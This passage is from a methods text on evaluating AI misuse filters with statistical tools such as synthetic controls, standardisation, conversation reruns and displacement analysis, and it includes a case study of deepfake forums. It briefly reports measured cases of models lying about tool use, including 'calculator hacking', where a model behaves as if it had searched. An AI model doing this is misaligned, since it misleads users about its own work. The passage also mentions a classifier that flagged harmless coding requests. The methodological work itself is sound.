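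A developer can avoid guessing by recording daily what share of each platform's traffic the filter covers, starting with the first internal trial.

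## Model updates and changes in who uses the system

The fifth premise is that nothing else changed when the mitigation took effect. Developers often break it by releasing a safeguard together with a new model, which has its own effect on misuse. A new model, price or access rule can also attract different users, changing the misuse rate even if no individual behaves differently.

### Why a joint release gives only a joint effect

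Suppose a filter and a model update both reach platform i. Let Dᵢₜ be 1 once the platform has the filter and Mᵢₜ be 1 once it runs the new model. The logarithm of the misuse rate is then

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + cₜ + θDᵢₜ + λMᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here θ is the effect of the filter, λ is the effect of the update, aᵢ is the platform's usual level, and cₜ is a common shock, which the analyst estimates from series that received neither change. If the filter and the update arrive together on every platform, D equals M in every week and the equation becomes

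yᵢₜ = aᵢ + cₜ + (θ + λ)Dᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Adding any number to θ and subtracting it from λ leaves every predicted rate the same. If the sum is −0.11, all of these explanations fit the data equally well:

| Effect of the filter (θ) | Effect of the update (λ) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| −0.21 (19% less misuse) | +0.10 (11% more) | −0.11 |
| −0.11 (10% less) | 0 | −0.11 |
| 0 | −0.11 (10% less) | −0.11 |
| +0.10 (11% more) | −0.21 (19% less) | −0.11 |

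Adding platforms only makes the estimate of the sum more precise. Even with 100 platforms, all four rows fit the data equally well. Staggered dates don't help if the two changes always happen together, because D and M stay equal. A Bayesian joint model would again split the sum using only its priors.

### Rollout patterns that separate the two

To separate the effects, the developer has to make one change without the other on at least one platform for a while. Suppose all five platforms get the new model on the same day, but only A, C and E get the filter. The log misuse rate then averages 0.36 below forecast on those three and 0.15 below forecast on B and D, so the estimated effect of the filter is −0.21. The standard error of this estimate is 0.091, about twice that of a five-platform average, but the subtraction cancels any error that all five forecasts share.

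This comparison assumes that the update alone would have had the same average effect on A, C and E as on B and D. That is doubtful if, say, A, C and E are chatbots and B and D are coding tools.

| Rollout | What the data can show |
|---|---|
| Filter and update together on some platforms, neither on the rest | Only the combined effect |
| Update everywhere, filter on some platforms | The filter's effect on the new model |
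| Filter everywhere, update on some platforms | The update's effect with the filter in place, and the filter's effect on the old model if there are also controls without the filter |
| Filter first, update some weeks later | The filter's effect on the old model, from the weeks in between |

The filter may affect the old and new models differently. In the next table, the new model already declines most of the requests that the filter would catch.

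| Misuse per 100,000 conversations | Without the filter | With the filter | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 30 | −25% |
| New model | 24 | 21.6 | −10% |

A developer that tested the filter on the old model would correctly report a 25% reduction in misuse, but the reduction on the new model would be only 10%. If the developer is about to retire the old model, it needs the 10% figure, which it can estimate only if some platforms run the new model without the filter.

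The gap between the two changes also has to be long enough. If Platform A's weekly noise has a standard deviation of 5 per 100,000 around a rate of 32, a four-week gap gives a standard error of about 0.08 for the log rate ratio, even with a perfect forecast. A one-week gap gives 0.16, which would be too large to detect most plausible effects.

### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its classifiers everywhere on the same day. No group of ordinary users had the model without the classifiers, so the classifiers' effect on misuse can't be separated from the model's.

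Anthropic's system card describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and went only to vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend important software. Comparing the two therefore holds the model constant but not the users. Mythos 5's users look for security flaws as part of their work, so their requests may resemble an attacker's more than an ordinary customer's do. Mythos 5 could have a higher rate of flagged requests than Fable 5 even if its users never misused it.

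Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier but the same model, which is the right pattern for studying a classifier. Anthropic restored access on its own platforms first, while customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait. Those customers could not serve as controls because they had no access to Fable 5 in the meantime. They would have been useful controls if they had kept using it with the old classifier, but that was hardly an option after a government had objected to that classifier.

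A later change to the biology classifier shows that holding the model fixed may not be enough to isolate a classifier's effect. In June, requests that the classifiers blocked went to Claude Opus 4.8, but by the time Anthropic announced the retrained classifier in August, they went to Opus 5. If the misuse rate counts harmful answers from the fallback model, a comparison between June and August also reflects the change in that model.

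The mitigation in Kimi K3.1 Pro was part of the model itself, so nobody could switch it off on just one platform. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. The Chinese company released it on its apps and developer interface on the same day in October 2026, and promised to publish the weights, the files that let anyone run the model.

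Moonshot separated the two effects by training a second version without the cuts and giving both versions an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Version | Tasks solved | Log ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | +1.00 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | −0.11 |

Comparing the new public model with the version without the cuts shows that the mitigation lowered the hacking score by about 10%, while the rest of the update nearly tripled it. Someone who compared only the two public models would have seen a 2.4-fold rise and might have concluded that the mitigation had failed. These are test scores, and misuse can't be measured for the version without the cuts because it was never available to the public.

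### The misuse rate as a weighted average of user groups

An update can also change the misuse rate by changing who uses the platform. The rate is a sum over groups of users,

R = Σ s₉r₉

where s₉ is group g's share of conversations and r₉ is its own misuse rate. Suppose free users have a rate of 50 per 100,000 conversations and paid users have a rate of 10, and the free share falls from 75% to 50%:

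0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40

0.50 × 50 + 0.50 × 10 = 30

Misuse per conversation falls by a quarter even though neither group has changed its behaviour. If the developer introduced a filter in the same month, a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop to the filter. Control series correct for this only if their user mix shifted in the same way. For example, a forecast from platforms with a stable mix would stay at 40.

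Now suppose the filter also works, and cuts the rate by 20% in both groups, to 40 and 8. The total is then 24, which is 40% below where it started. To remove the effect of the shift, the analyst applies the new group rates to the old mix:

0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 8 = 32

This is 20% below 40, and 20% is the correct estimate of the filter's effect. Demographers call this calculation direct standardisation and use it to compare death rates between countries with different age structures. On a log scale, the total change of −0.51 is the sum of −0.29 from the change in the mix of users and −0.22 from the filter.

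The choice of fixed user mix matters if the filter affects the groups differently. If it cuts misuse by 30% among free users and not at all among paid ones, the overall reduction is 28% on a platform where 75% of users are free but only 11% where 10% are. An analyst who pools such platforms would find heterogeneity that comes only from their user mixes. Standardising every platform to the same mix removes this heterogeneity, and the analyst should state the mix used.

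For a BSTS analysis, the analyst calculates the standardised weekly rate for the treated platform and each control platform, then fits the model to those series. Standardising adds noise when a group shrinks. Suppose a platform has 100,000 conversations a week and the share that are free drops from 75% to 5%. The 5,000 remaining free conversations produce an average of 2.5 misuse events a week, but their rate still has a weight of 75%. The standardised weekly rate then has a standard error of 24 per 100,000, about seven times that of the unadjusted rate.

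Evaluators can't calculate a later misuse rate for the old mix of users if one group in that mix has disappeared. For example, after X limited image creation on Grok to subscribers, almost no unverified users remained whose misuse rate could be measured.

Developers can standardise only for characteristics they record. Subscription status is a crude one, and what people use the system for may matter more. In spring 2026, Anthropic sampled about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, its coding tool, from before and after a model release so that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could compare usage. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that Claude read each conversation and answered the researchers' fixed questions about it, such as what task the user was working on. An analyst could use these tasks as the groups in the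 formula and measure each one's share of conversations this way.

That sample leaves out team, enterprise and API customers, so someone who moved from a personal account to an employer's would drop out of it. The tool also doesn't follow people over time. If the share of security work rises after a release, an analyst can't tell whether existing users took up security work or new users arrived to do it.

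### When the mitigation drives users away

Standardisation removes the effect of every change in the user mix, including changes that the filter caused. For example, if the filter irritates free users so much that two-thirds of them leave, and everyone who stays behaves as before, the standardised estimate will exclude the effect of that change in mix.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
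| Free conversations | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| Paid conversations | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Misuse events | 40 | 15 |
| Misuse per 100,000 conversations | 40 | 30 |
| Misuse per 100,000, standardised to the old mix | 40 | 40 |

The filter reduced misuse events on the platform by more than 60%, but it also drove away almost 50,000 harmless conversations, so few developers would call it a success. The standardised rate correctly shows that the filter did not make a conversation with a given kind of user less likely to involve misuse, but it does not capture the fall in total misuse events.

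The bias can also make a useful filter look harmful. Anthropic said the classifier it added to Fable 5 in July flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. If such false alarms drove away a fifth of a platform's harmless users while everyone who misused it stayed, a misuse rate of 40 events per 100,000 users would rise to 50 with no increase in the number of events.

An analyst should adjust for changes in the mix of users caused by a price cut or a marketing campaign. Changes caused by the filter should count as part of its effect if the question is how much misuse it prevented. The mix alone doesn't show why it changed, but the analyst can use the control platforms to forecast what it would have been without the filter. Suppose they predict that 70% of Platform A's users would be on the free tier, but the actual share is 50%. The forecast of misuse without the filter should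 then use 70%. This works only if nothing else on Platform A changed the share at the same time.

The analyst can also fix the groups before the rollout by listing the accounts active in the month before the filter, recording whether each was free or paid, and counting misuse per 1,000 listed accounts afterward. Users who leave remain on the list with zero events, and users who upgrade remain in the free group, so neither change alters the denominator. Some listed accounts will become less active even without the filter, as the core users of r/The_Donald probably would have without intervention, so the analyst must use the same rule to list accounts on the control platforms. People who join after the rollout need a separate analysis.

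### How much rates move within and between releases

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these problems matter in practice. It analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced. An AI grader with fixed instructions checked the model's last reply in each conversation for 20 categories of bad behaviour. Here are the rates for four of those categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

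| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |

If OpenAI had launched a useless filter against violent wrongdoing together with GPT-5.4, a before-and-after comparison would have shown a 36% reduction in violent wrongdoing. The same comparison for a useless filter against hateful content would have shown that hateful content more than doubled.

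The rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared each category's week-to-week variation within a release with its change from one release to the next. The median variation within a release was larger than the median change between releases. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between releases were larger, so the largest changes came with new models. The comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because the data covered too little of its time in use.

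Williams and colleagues warn that updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, confound the comparison. A change within a release may therefore reflect one of OpenAI's updates instead of a change in users. Chance must also account for some of the variation. The study used about 200,000 conversations from 14 weeks of GPT-5, or about 14,000 a week, so a category with 5 cases per 100,000 would average less than one case a week. The variation within a release is still a good reason not to treat the weeks before a filter as a reliable baseline just because no new model came out.

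The 20 categories classify what the model wrote, not what the user intended. Nine of them, such as lying about the use of tools, can occur without the user misusing the model. In the others, a malicious request does not count if the model refused it, and a novelist counts the same as someone planning an attack if both get the same forbidden answer. The table is therefore closer to a record of forbidden answers than of attempts to get them, and some of those answers harmed nobody.

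### Rerunning stored conversations

Williams and colleagues collected these rates to test a method of predicting them before release. They cut recent conversations off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of these replies with a given problem as their forecast of that problem's rate in the new model.

A developer can use the same procedure to test a mitigation by running each stored opening with and without it. If opening h makes up a share P(h) of traffic, and configuration m gives a forbidden reply to it with probability p(m, h), the misuse rate is

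R(m) = Σ P(h) · p(m, h)

This is the user-mix formula with each opening treated as its own group. Both runs use the same P(h), so changes in who uses the system cannot affect the comparison.

Rerunning can also separate the effect of a filter from that of a model update released on the same day. The developer runs the openings through the old and new models, each with and without the filter, to fill in all four cells of the earlier table. This only works if the developer kept the old model and the openings. Anthropic could run openings from Fable 5 through the Mythos 5 configuration, and Moonshot could use its version without the cuts.

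For a filter that only blocks replies, the developer should generate each reply once and check whether the filter would have stopped it. Suppose a million openings give 400 forbidden replies, and the filter lets 324 of them through. The log rate ratio is −0.21, with a standard error of 0.024. Generating separate sets of replies with and without the filter would raise the standard error to about 0.075, because the sets would also differ by chance. A mitigation built into training changes the replies, so the developer has to generate separate sets and accept the larger error.

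Rerunning stored conversation openings doesn't show how users adapt to the filter. In the earlier example of people who try up to five times, retries limited the fall in completions to 43%, but rerunning the old attempts would show only the 70% drop in success per attempt. It would also miss people who give up after a warning and people who learn to disguise their requests. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. But they were comparing models, and users have a stronger reason to change what they write next when a filter blocks them.

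The rerun estimate measures the filter's immediate effect on past requests, while the estimate from platform records also includes people's reactions to the filter. If both estimates are sound and the rerun gives 70% while the records give 43%, the difference gives the developer some indication of how persistent its users are.

Forecast rates correlated strongly with actual rates across categories (r = 0.91 on a log scale), and most were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

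Williams and colleagues traced the sources of error by also having GPT-5.4 rerun its own conversations. Apart from chance, any gap between those replies and GPT-5.4's real ones must come from differences between the test environment and the real one. This mismatch explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT, and they have since fixed that software. Without the mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, from using conversation openings from an older model's traffic.

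A factor of 2.5 is still far larger than the effect of a filter that cuts misuse by 19%. The forecasts were also poor at predicting small changes. For the categories of disallowed content, they got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, but in only 8 of 14 cases where it changed by less. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate on average than a forecast of no change.

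Comparing runs with and without a filter should be more accurate than this, because both runs share the same environment and openings. If the test environment doubles the rate in both runs, the ratio is still correct. The errors would not cancel if the filter relied on information missing from the stored opening, such as the account's history of violations. Williams and colleagues did not test their method on mitigations, so its accuracy for this purpose is unknown.

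Misuse through AI agents is harder to rerun, since the result depends on files, websites and other software that have changed since the original conversation. The researchers had another AI model simulate the responses of these tools in OpenAI employees' coding sessions, then asked a third model to pick the real session over the simulated one. At first, the third model picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

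Measuring very rare misuse requires rerunning more conversation openings than a developer can usually process. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Deletion rules also limit what a developer can rerun. Anthropic keeps business customers' conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days and then deletes them in almost all cases. A developer with a similar rule would have to rerun conversations within that time.

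Outsiders can try the method on public chat logs such as WildChat. With 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. To test a filter this way, however, outsiders would need access to the model without the filter.

### Hidden differences and proximal difference-in-differences

Some differences between groups of users are not recorded. If the influence of these differences on misuse changes over time, neither standardisation nor an ordinary comparison with a control platform will remove the bias. Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this problem in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*. They developed it for drug trials in which patients on a placebo later switch to the drug, but they say it also applies to online experiments.

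Suppose a developer withholds the filter from a randomly chosen holdout group on Platform A for a month and then gives it to everyone. Six months later, the developer wants to know what the holdout group's misuse rate would have been without the filter. Platform F never gets the filter. On both platforms, some people follow forums where jailbreaks circulate, but the developer doesn't know who they are. Over the six months, new jailbreaks raise the misuse rate among these followers by 60 per 100,000 and don't change it among everyone else.

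Followers account for 20% of the holdout's conversations and 10% of Platform F's, so without the filter the holdout's rate would have risen by 12, while Platform F's rises by 6. Ordinary difference-in-differences forecasts the holdout's rate without the filter by adding Platform F's rise to the holdout's starting rate. If the starting rate was 32, the forecast is 38, but the true counterfactual is 44. If the observed rate is 36, the filter has cut misuse by 18%, but the estimated reduction is 5%.

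The method uses two proxies, which are indirect signs of the hidden trait. The first, W, must be available on both platforms. Suppose W is whether a person wrote long custom instructions before the trial, which 80% of followers and 20% of other people did. The second, Z, is needed only on Platform F. Suppose Z is whether a person joined through a promotion that attracted few followers.

| Group | Share with long custom instructions | Rise in misuse per 100,000 |
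|---|---|---|
| Platform F, joined through the promotion | 23% | 3 |
| Platform F, everyone else | 29% | 9 |
| Platform A, holdout | 32% | 12 (predicted) |

Between the two groups on Platform F, the rise is larger by 1 for each extra percentage point of people with long instructions. The second group's rise is 9 and the holdout is three points above that group, so the holdout's predicted rise is 9 + 3 = 12, which is correct. Matching people on whether they wrote long instructions would have given a rise of about 7, because the instructions are an imperfect sign of who follows the forums.

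In general, the analyst looks for a function d of W and the recorded characteristics X that satisfies

E[ Y₀ − Yₚᵣₑ − d(W, X) | Z, X ] = 0

on the outside platform, where Yₚᵣₑ is the outcome during the trial and Y₀ is the later one. The counterfactual for the holdout is then its average of Yₚᵣₑ + d(W, X). In the example, d is 80 for people with long instructions and −20 for everyone else.

The two platforms may start from different misuse rates, an advantage over methods that require equal levels. But among people with the same recorded and hidden traits, misuse must change by the same amount on both platforms. Custom instructions must be as common among followers on A as among followers on F, and the same must hold for non-followers. Joining through the promotion must be related to the rise in misuse only through the hidden trait. The proxies must also vary enough. If the hidden trait has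 three levels, each proxy needs at least three.

Weak proxies make the estimate very noisy. If the two groups on Platform F had shares of 26% and 27% and rises of 6 and 7, the calculation would still predict 12. But with a standard error of 1 on each measured rise, the prediction would have a standard error of 7.8, compared with 1.6 for the groups in the table.

For online experiments, Park and colleagues suggest using earlier activity or use of unrelated features as W. For Z, they suggest network delay, the timing of a promotional banner, or engagement in unrelated past tests. Some of these proxies seem risky for studying misuse. Network delay, for example, varies by country, and so do the news, laws and school holidays that may change misuse rates. Developers would need to argue for each proxy separately, since they can't prove from the data that it is valid. Park and colleagues offer a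 check that can expose some violations if the trial has several measurements over time.

The method has so far passed only tests on artificial data. In one test, modelled on an Alzheimer's trial, its bias was −0.005 with a standard error of 0.48, while three existing methods had biases between −0.54 and −0.90. The researchers generated these data with a hidden trait and a suitable proxy for it, which favours their method. They also report that it nearly always did better than the alternatives when they broke its assumptions mildly or moderately.

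The method needs a randomised holdout, so a developer that gave everyone the filter on the first day can't use it. The method also can't, by itself, separate the effect of a filter from that of a model update. If everyone on Platform A gets the new model when the holdout ends, Platform F has to get it too. Otherwise the forecast is for Platform A with neither change, and the estimate combines the effects of the filter and the update.

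## Misuse that moves to other platforms

The second premise is that the filter on Platform A leaves the control series alone. Statisticians call this no interference. It means that a platform's misuse rate depends only on whether that platform itself has the filter. If platform j is a control, then in every week after the rollout

Yⱼₜ = Yⱼₜ(0)

where Yⱼₜ(0) is the rate it would have had if no platform had the filter. This fails if people whom the filter blocks on Platform A try again on platform j.

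Suppose Platform A and one control platform each have 100,000 conversations and, without a filter, would each have had 40 misuse events. A filter on Platform A removes 10 events there, but 6 of them reappear on the control platform.

| | Without the filter | With the filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Control platform | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Both together | 80 | 76 | −4 |
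| A minus the control | 0 | −16 | −16 |

The comparison gives an estimate of 16 fewer events on platform A, but the actual reduction is ten events on A and four across the two platforms. The developer would report a 35% reduction when misuse fell by 25% on A and by 5% overall.

Using a control platform that nobody moves to would correct the first error and give an estimate of −10 for Platform A. The total would still be −4, because the six events happen whether or not the analyst uses the receiving platform as a control. Spreading the weight over many controls has the same limitation. If the six events were spread evenly over 20 controls of equal size and weight, the estimate would be −10.3, which is close to the true effect on A but still far from the total of −4.

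It helps to work out the direction of the bias in advance. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) studied Google's AI search using Reddit's sexual forums as controls. Pornhub's owner had blocked its sites in over 20 US states because of age-verification laws, and some of its visitors may have gone to those forums. That would raise the control series and make the positive effect in this study look too small. In a study of a filter, the same rise would make the filter seem to reduce misuse more than it did.

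### Correcting for a contaminated control

Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, show that the bias equals the spillover multiplied by the control's weight. If θ is the true effect on Platform A, γ is the spillover onto Platform B, and w is B's weight in A's forecast, the estimate for A is θ − wγ. They also forecast B from the other platforms, including A. If A has weight l in that forecast, the estimate for B is γ − lθ. The analyst knows both weights and both estimates, and can therefore solve the two equations for θ and γ.

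Suppose a third platform is unaffected, and each forecast gives half its weight to that platform and half to the other affected one. The estimate for A is −10 − 3 = −13, and the estimate for B is 6 + 5 = 11. Then

θ = (−13 + ½ × 11) / (1 − ½ × ½) = −10

and γ comes out at 6. The developer recovers both the effect on A and the displacement to B.

The method needs a good forecast for both platforms, and the analyst must know in advance which platforms may have received displaced users. It also becomes unstable when the affected platforms depend heavily on each other. With weights of 0.9, the denominator is 0.19, so an error of 1 in A's estimate becomes an error of more than 5. In the two-platform example, both weights are 1, so the denominator is zero and there is no solution.

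Dropping the suspect control is simpler but can spoil the match. In the German reunification example, the estimated effect on West German income is about 42% more negative, on average, when Austria is dropped than under the inclusive method. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) notes that contaminated units are often crucial to a good synthetic control. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* gives bounds on the bias from keeping a contaminated control or dropping a clean one.

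### Deepfake forums and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as one intervention and looked for its effects on three other sites. Their treated series therefore come from sites that the misuse might have moved to.

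| Site | Treated series | Possible controls on the same site |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, a forum where most threads concern one person | The "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" subforum | 31 other subforums, such as those for OnlyFans and Instagram pictures |
| Website B, where users label their own posts | The categories "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities" | 65 other categories of pornography |
| 4chan, an anonymous message board | The "Adult Requests" board | 12 other adult boards |

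The researchers withheld the names of two sites to avoid sending them visitors. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025, covering about 25 weeks before the vote and 23 after. On Websites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months. For each series, they built a synthetic control from a convex combination of series from the other parts of the same site. On 4chan, they read 1,000 opening posts from the requests board and found that 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. Many of the targets were classmates, colleagues or girlfriends.

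| Series | Average weekly gap after the vote | Error ratio | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, posts | +737 | 79 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, contributors | +111 | 26 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" posts | +103 | 68 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" contributors | +11 | 15 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" posts | +17 | 6 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
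| Website B, "Celebrities" posts | −65 | 27 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests board posts | +3,294 | 43 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap is about half of the treated subforum's average weekly posts on Website A, a third on 4chan and a ninth for "AI-generated" posts on Website B. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved deepfake activity between platforms instead of reducing it.

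### Why ten units cannot give a p-value below 0.10

The p-values come from a permutation test. The analyst pretends that each control in turn was the treated unit, builds a synthetic control for it from the others, and divides its mean squared gap after the intervention by its mean squared gap before. This is the error ratio in the table. The p-value is the share of all units, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's:

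p = (1/N) × (number of units with Rᵢ ≥ R of the treated unit)

The treated unit is always included in the placebo test's p-value, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/N, where N is the total number of units. Nine controls on 4chan passed the researchers' checks on data quality and fit, so N was ten including the requests board. Even if posts on that board had risen a thousandfold, p would still have been 0.10. A significant result at the usual 5% level requires at least 20 units. Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, point out that the test has no power at significance levels below 1/N.

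Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro explain this limit but still mark the 4chan result as significant because it has the lowest attainable value. With ten units, that rule would give a false positive 10% of the time even under ideal conditions.

Some methods give finer p-values, but they have drawbacks. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) had six controls, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/7, or 0.143. Adding seven false intervention dates in the pre-period lowered that minimum to 1/14, or 0.071. But those dates were only a quarter apart and their windows overlapped heavily, so they provide much less information than seven independent tests. Lei and Sudijono leave out two units at a time, which gives many more comparisons. With ten units, their general guarantee allows a false positive rate of 10% at a nominal 5%, although the rate was usually much lower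 in their simulations.

The test also assumes that every unit was equally likely to be the treated one, which is hard to defend here because the law targeted deepfakes. A p-value of 0.037 on Website A means that the deepfake subforum departed from its forecast more sharply than 26 other subforums did. Something else specific to deepfakes in 2025 could have caused that.

### Did the activity move, or did it grow?

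Posts that would otherwise have gone to MrDeepfakes probably explain only a small part of the increase on other sites. MrDeepfakes had 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 posts a week. The gap on Website A alone is more than five times as large. Website A also gained 111 extra newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks, or about 2,550 in all, which is more than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes. The comparison is rough, because MrDeepfakes may have been busier near its end, people who had only watched there may have started posting elsewhere, and someone who returns after a long break can count twice.

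General growth in AI imagery is a strong rival explanation. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, hosted over 34,000 models for generating images of celebrities, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times. As such tools spread, they would increase posts in a deepfake subforum much more than in one for ordinary pornography. The growth would then be largely absent from the controls, so it would appear in the synthetic control estimate as an effect of the law.

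A series that grows steadily relative to its synthetic control starts below it, crosses it during the pre-period and ends above it. Website A's deepfake subforum was below its control in November and December, as was 4chan's requests board before April. If a series rises by the same number of posts relative to its control every week, then with 25 weeks of data before the vote and 23 after, the error ratio is about 12, however fast the series grows. Random noise would lower the ratio. The five series that ranked first have ratios from 15 to 79, so steady growth alone does not explain them, but growth that sped up during 2025 could.

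The timing also differs between the sites. On Website A, activity began to diverge from the forecast in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and seven before MrDeepfakes closed. On Website B, "AI-generated" posts dipped slightly until mid-June and then rose sharply, which is late if people were looking for a replacement for a site that closed in early May. However, the number of new contributors to Website B increased immediately after the closure.

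An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 April until 25 April, three days before the vote. Posts did not return to their earlier trend until about 19 May. The synthetic control corrects for the outage only if all the boards recovered at the same pace, but people who had saved up requests for 11 days might have returned to the requests board sooner.

British enforcement overlapped with the same period. Ofcom announced on 3 March that it would enforce the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content, and sites had to assess their risks by 16 March. Other companies were also changing their rules. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai banned models of real people in May, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws.

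Changes in labelling may explain part of the result on Website B. If users stopped labelling posts "Celebrities" and chose "AI-generated" instead, the first series would fall and the second would rise with no change in what they posted. The "AI-generated" category can also include pictures of people who don't exist.

The deepfake subforum on Website A, which appears to ignore removal requests, grew proportionally much more than the one on Website B, which generally seems to honour them. This does fit the researchers' reading, since we would expect the same pattern if people were moving to sites where they felt safer from the law. The study is good evidence that deepfake activity did not collapse on these three sites, but weak evidence that the law or the closure moved it there.

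### What backdating can settle

People may react to a law or a filter before it takes effect, which is called anticipation. If they do, the last weeks of the pre-period already contain part of the effect. Backdating moves the assumed start of the intervention earlier, so those weeks no longer influence the forecast.

For Website A, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start of the post-period from 28 April to 16 March, the British deadline. The average gap in posts went from 737 to 763 a week, and the gap in contributors from 111 to 103. The error ratio for posts rose from 79 to 635 because the pre-period no longer included the weeks in which the series were already drifting apart, which made the ratio's denominator smaller. The rise does not mean the effect was eight times as strong.

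The result therefore does not depend on fitting the forecast to those six weeks. Backdating can't show why the increase began in March. Users might have anticipated the American law, reacted to British enforcement, or adopted better image tools, and any of these would produce the same curve. Users could hardly have anticipated that a service provider would drop MrDeepfakes in May.

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Impact of New York's Bail Reform* (2021) distinguishes this check from an in-time placebo test, which also uses an earlier date but covers only the period before the real intervention, when there should be no effect. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), researchers moved the start back by an hour and found no clear effect on any measure before the notes appeared. Website A would probably fail this test, because its gap was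 already visible by mid-April. Attributing that failure to anticipation would require separate evidence, such as posts in which users discuss the coming law.

A developer can reduce the problem by not announcing a filter's launch date, or by ending the pre-period before the announcement.

### Why an average would hide displacement

Pooling treats each platform's effect as a separate response to the same mitigation. Displacement links these effects, because misuse that leaves one platform appears on another. In the opening example, the log rate ratios are −0.29 on Platform A and +0.14 on the control. Their average is −0.07, a 7% reduction that matches neither platform's change and doesn't show that six events moved. In a random-effects model, the difference would appear only as heterogeneity.

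Averaging the three deepfake sites would be no better. The mean gap in posts for Website A, 4chan and the "AI-generated" category is 1,378 a week, but it mixes uploads on two sites with all posts, including replies, on the third. It also combines a rise that began before the vote with two that began after it. An average of log rate ratios could not include MrDeepfakes, because its activity fell to zero. To find out whether activity moved or grew, an analyst would need to add the gains and losses on all the sites, including MrDeepfakes.

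### Where to look for displaced misuse

A developer can start by listing the places where blocked users might go. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology that support intimate deepfakes, from training data to payment processors, and calls for research on how an intervention against one affects the others. But a list made before the rollout can miss the most important destination. After Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, many members moved to MrDeepfakes, a site created a week after the ban.

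Open-weight models are harder to monitor, because people can run them on their own computers without leaving a record of what they make. Uploads and downloads are indirect evidence of misuse. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image models advertised for uses that major model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. CivArchive, a site that lists copies of models from elsewhere, still offered 997 that Civitai had removed. CivArchive's listings also jumped on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

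Wang and colleagues describe that jump as a migration, but the number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Copying a model doesn't remove the original, so the jump shows that people were preserving access but doesn't measure how much use moved.

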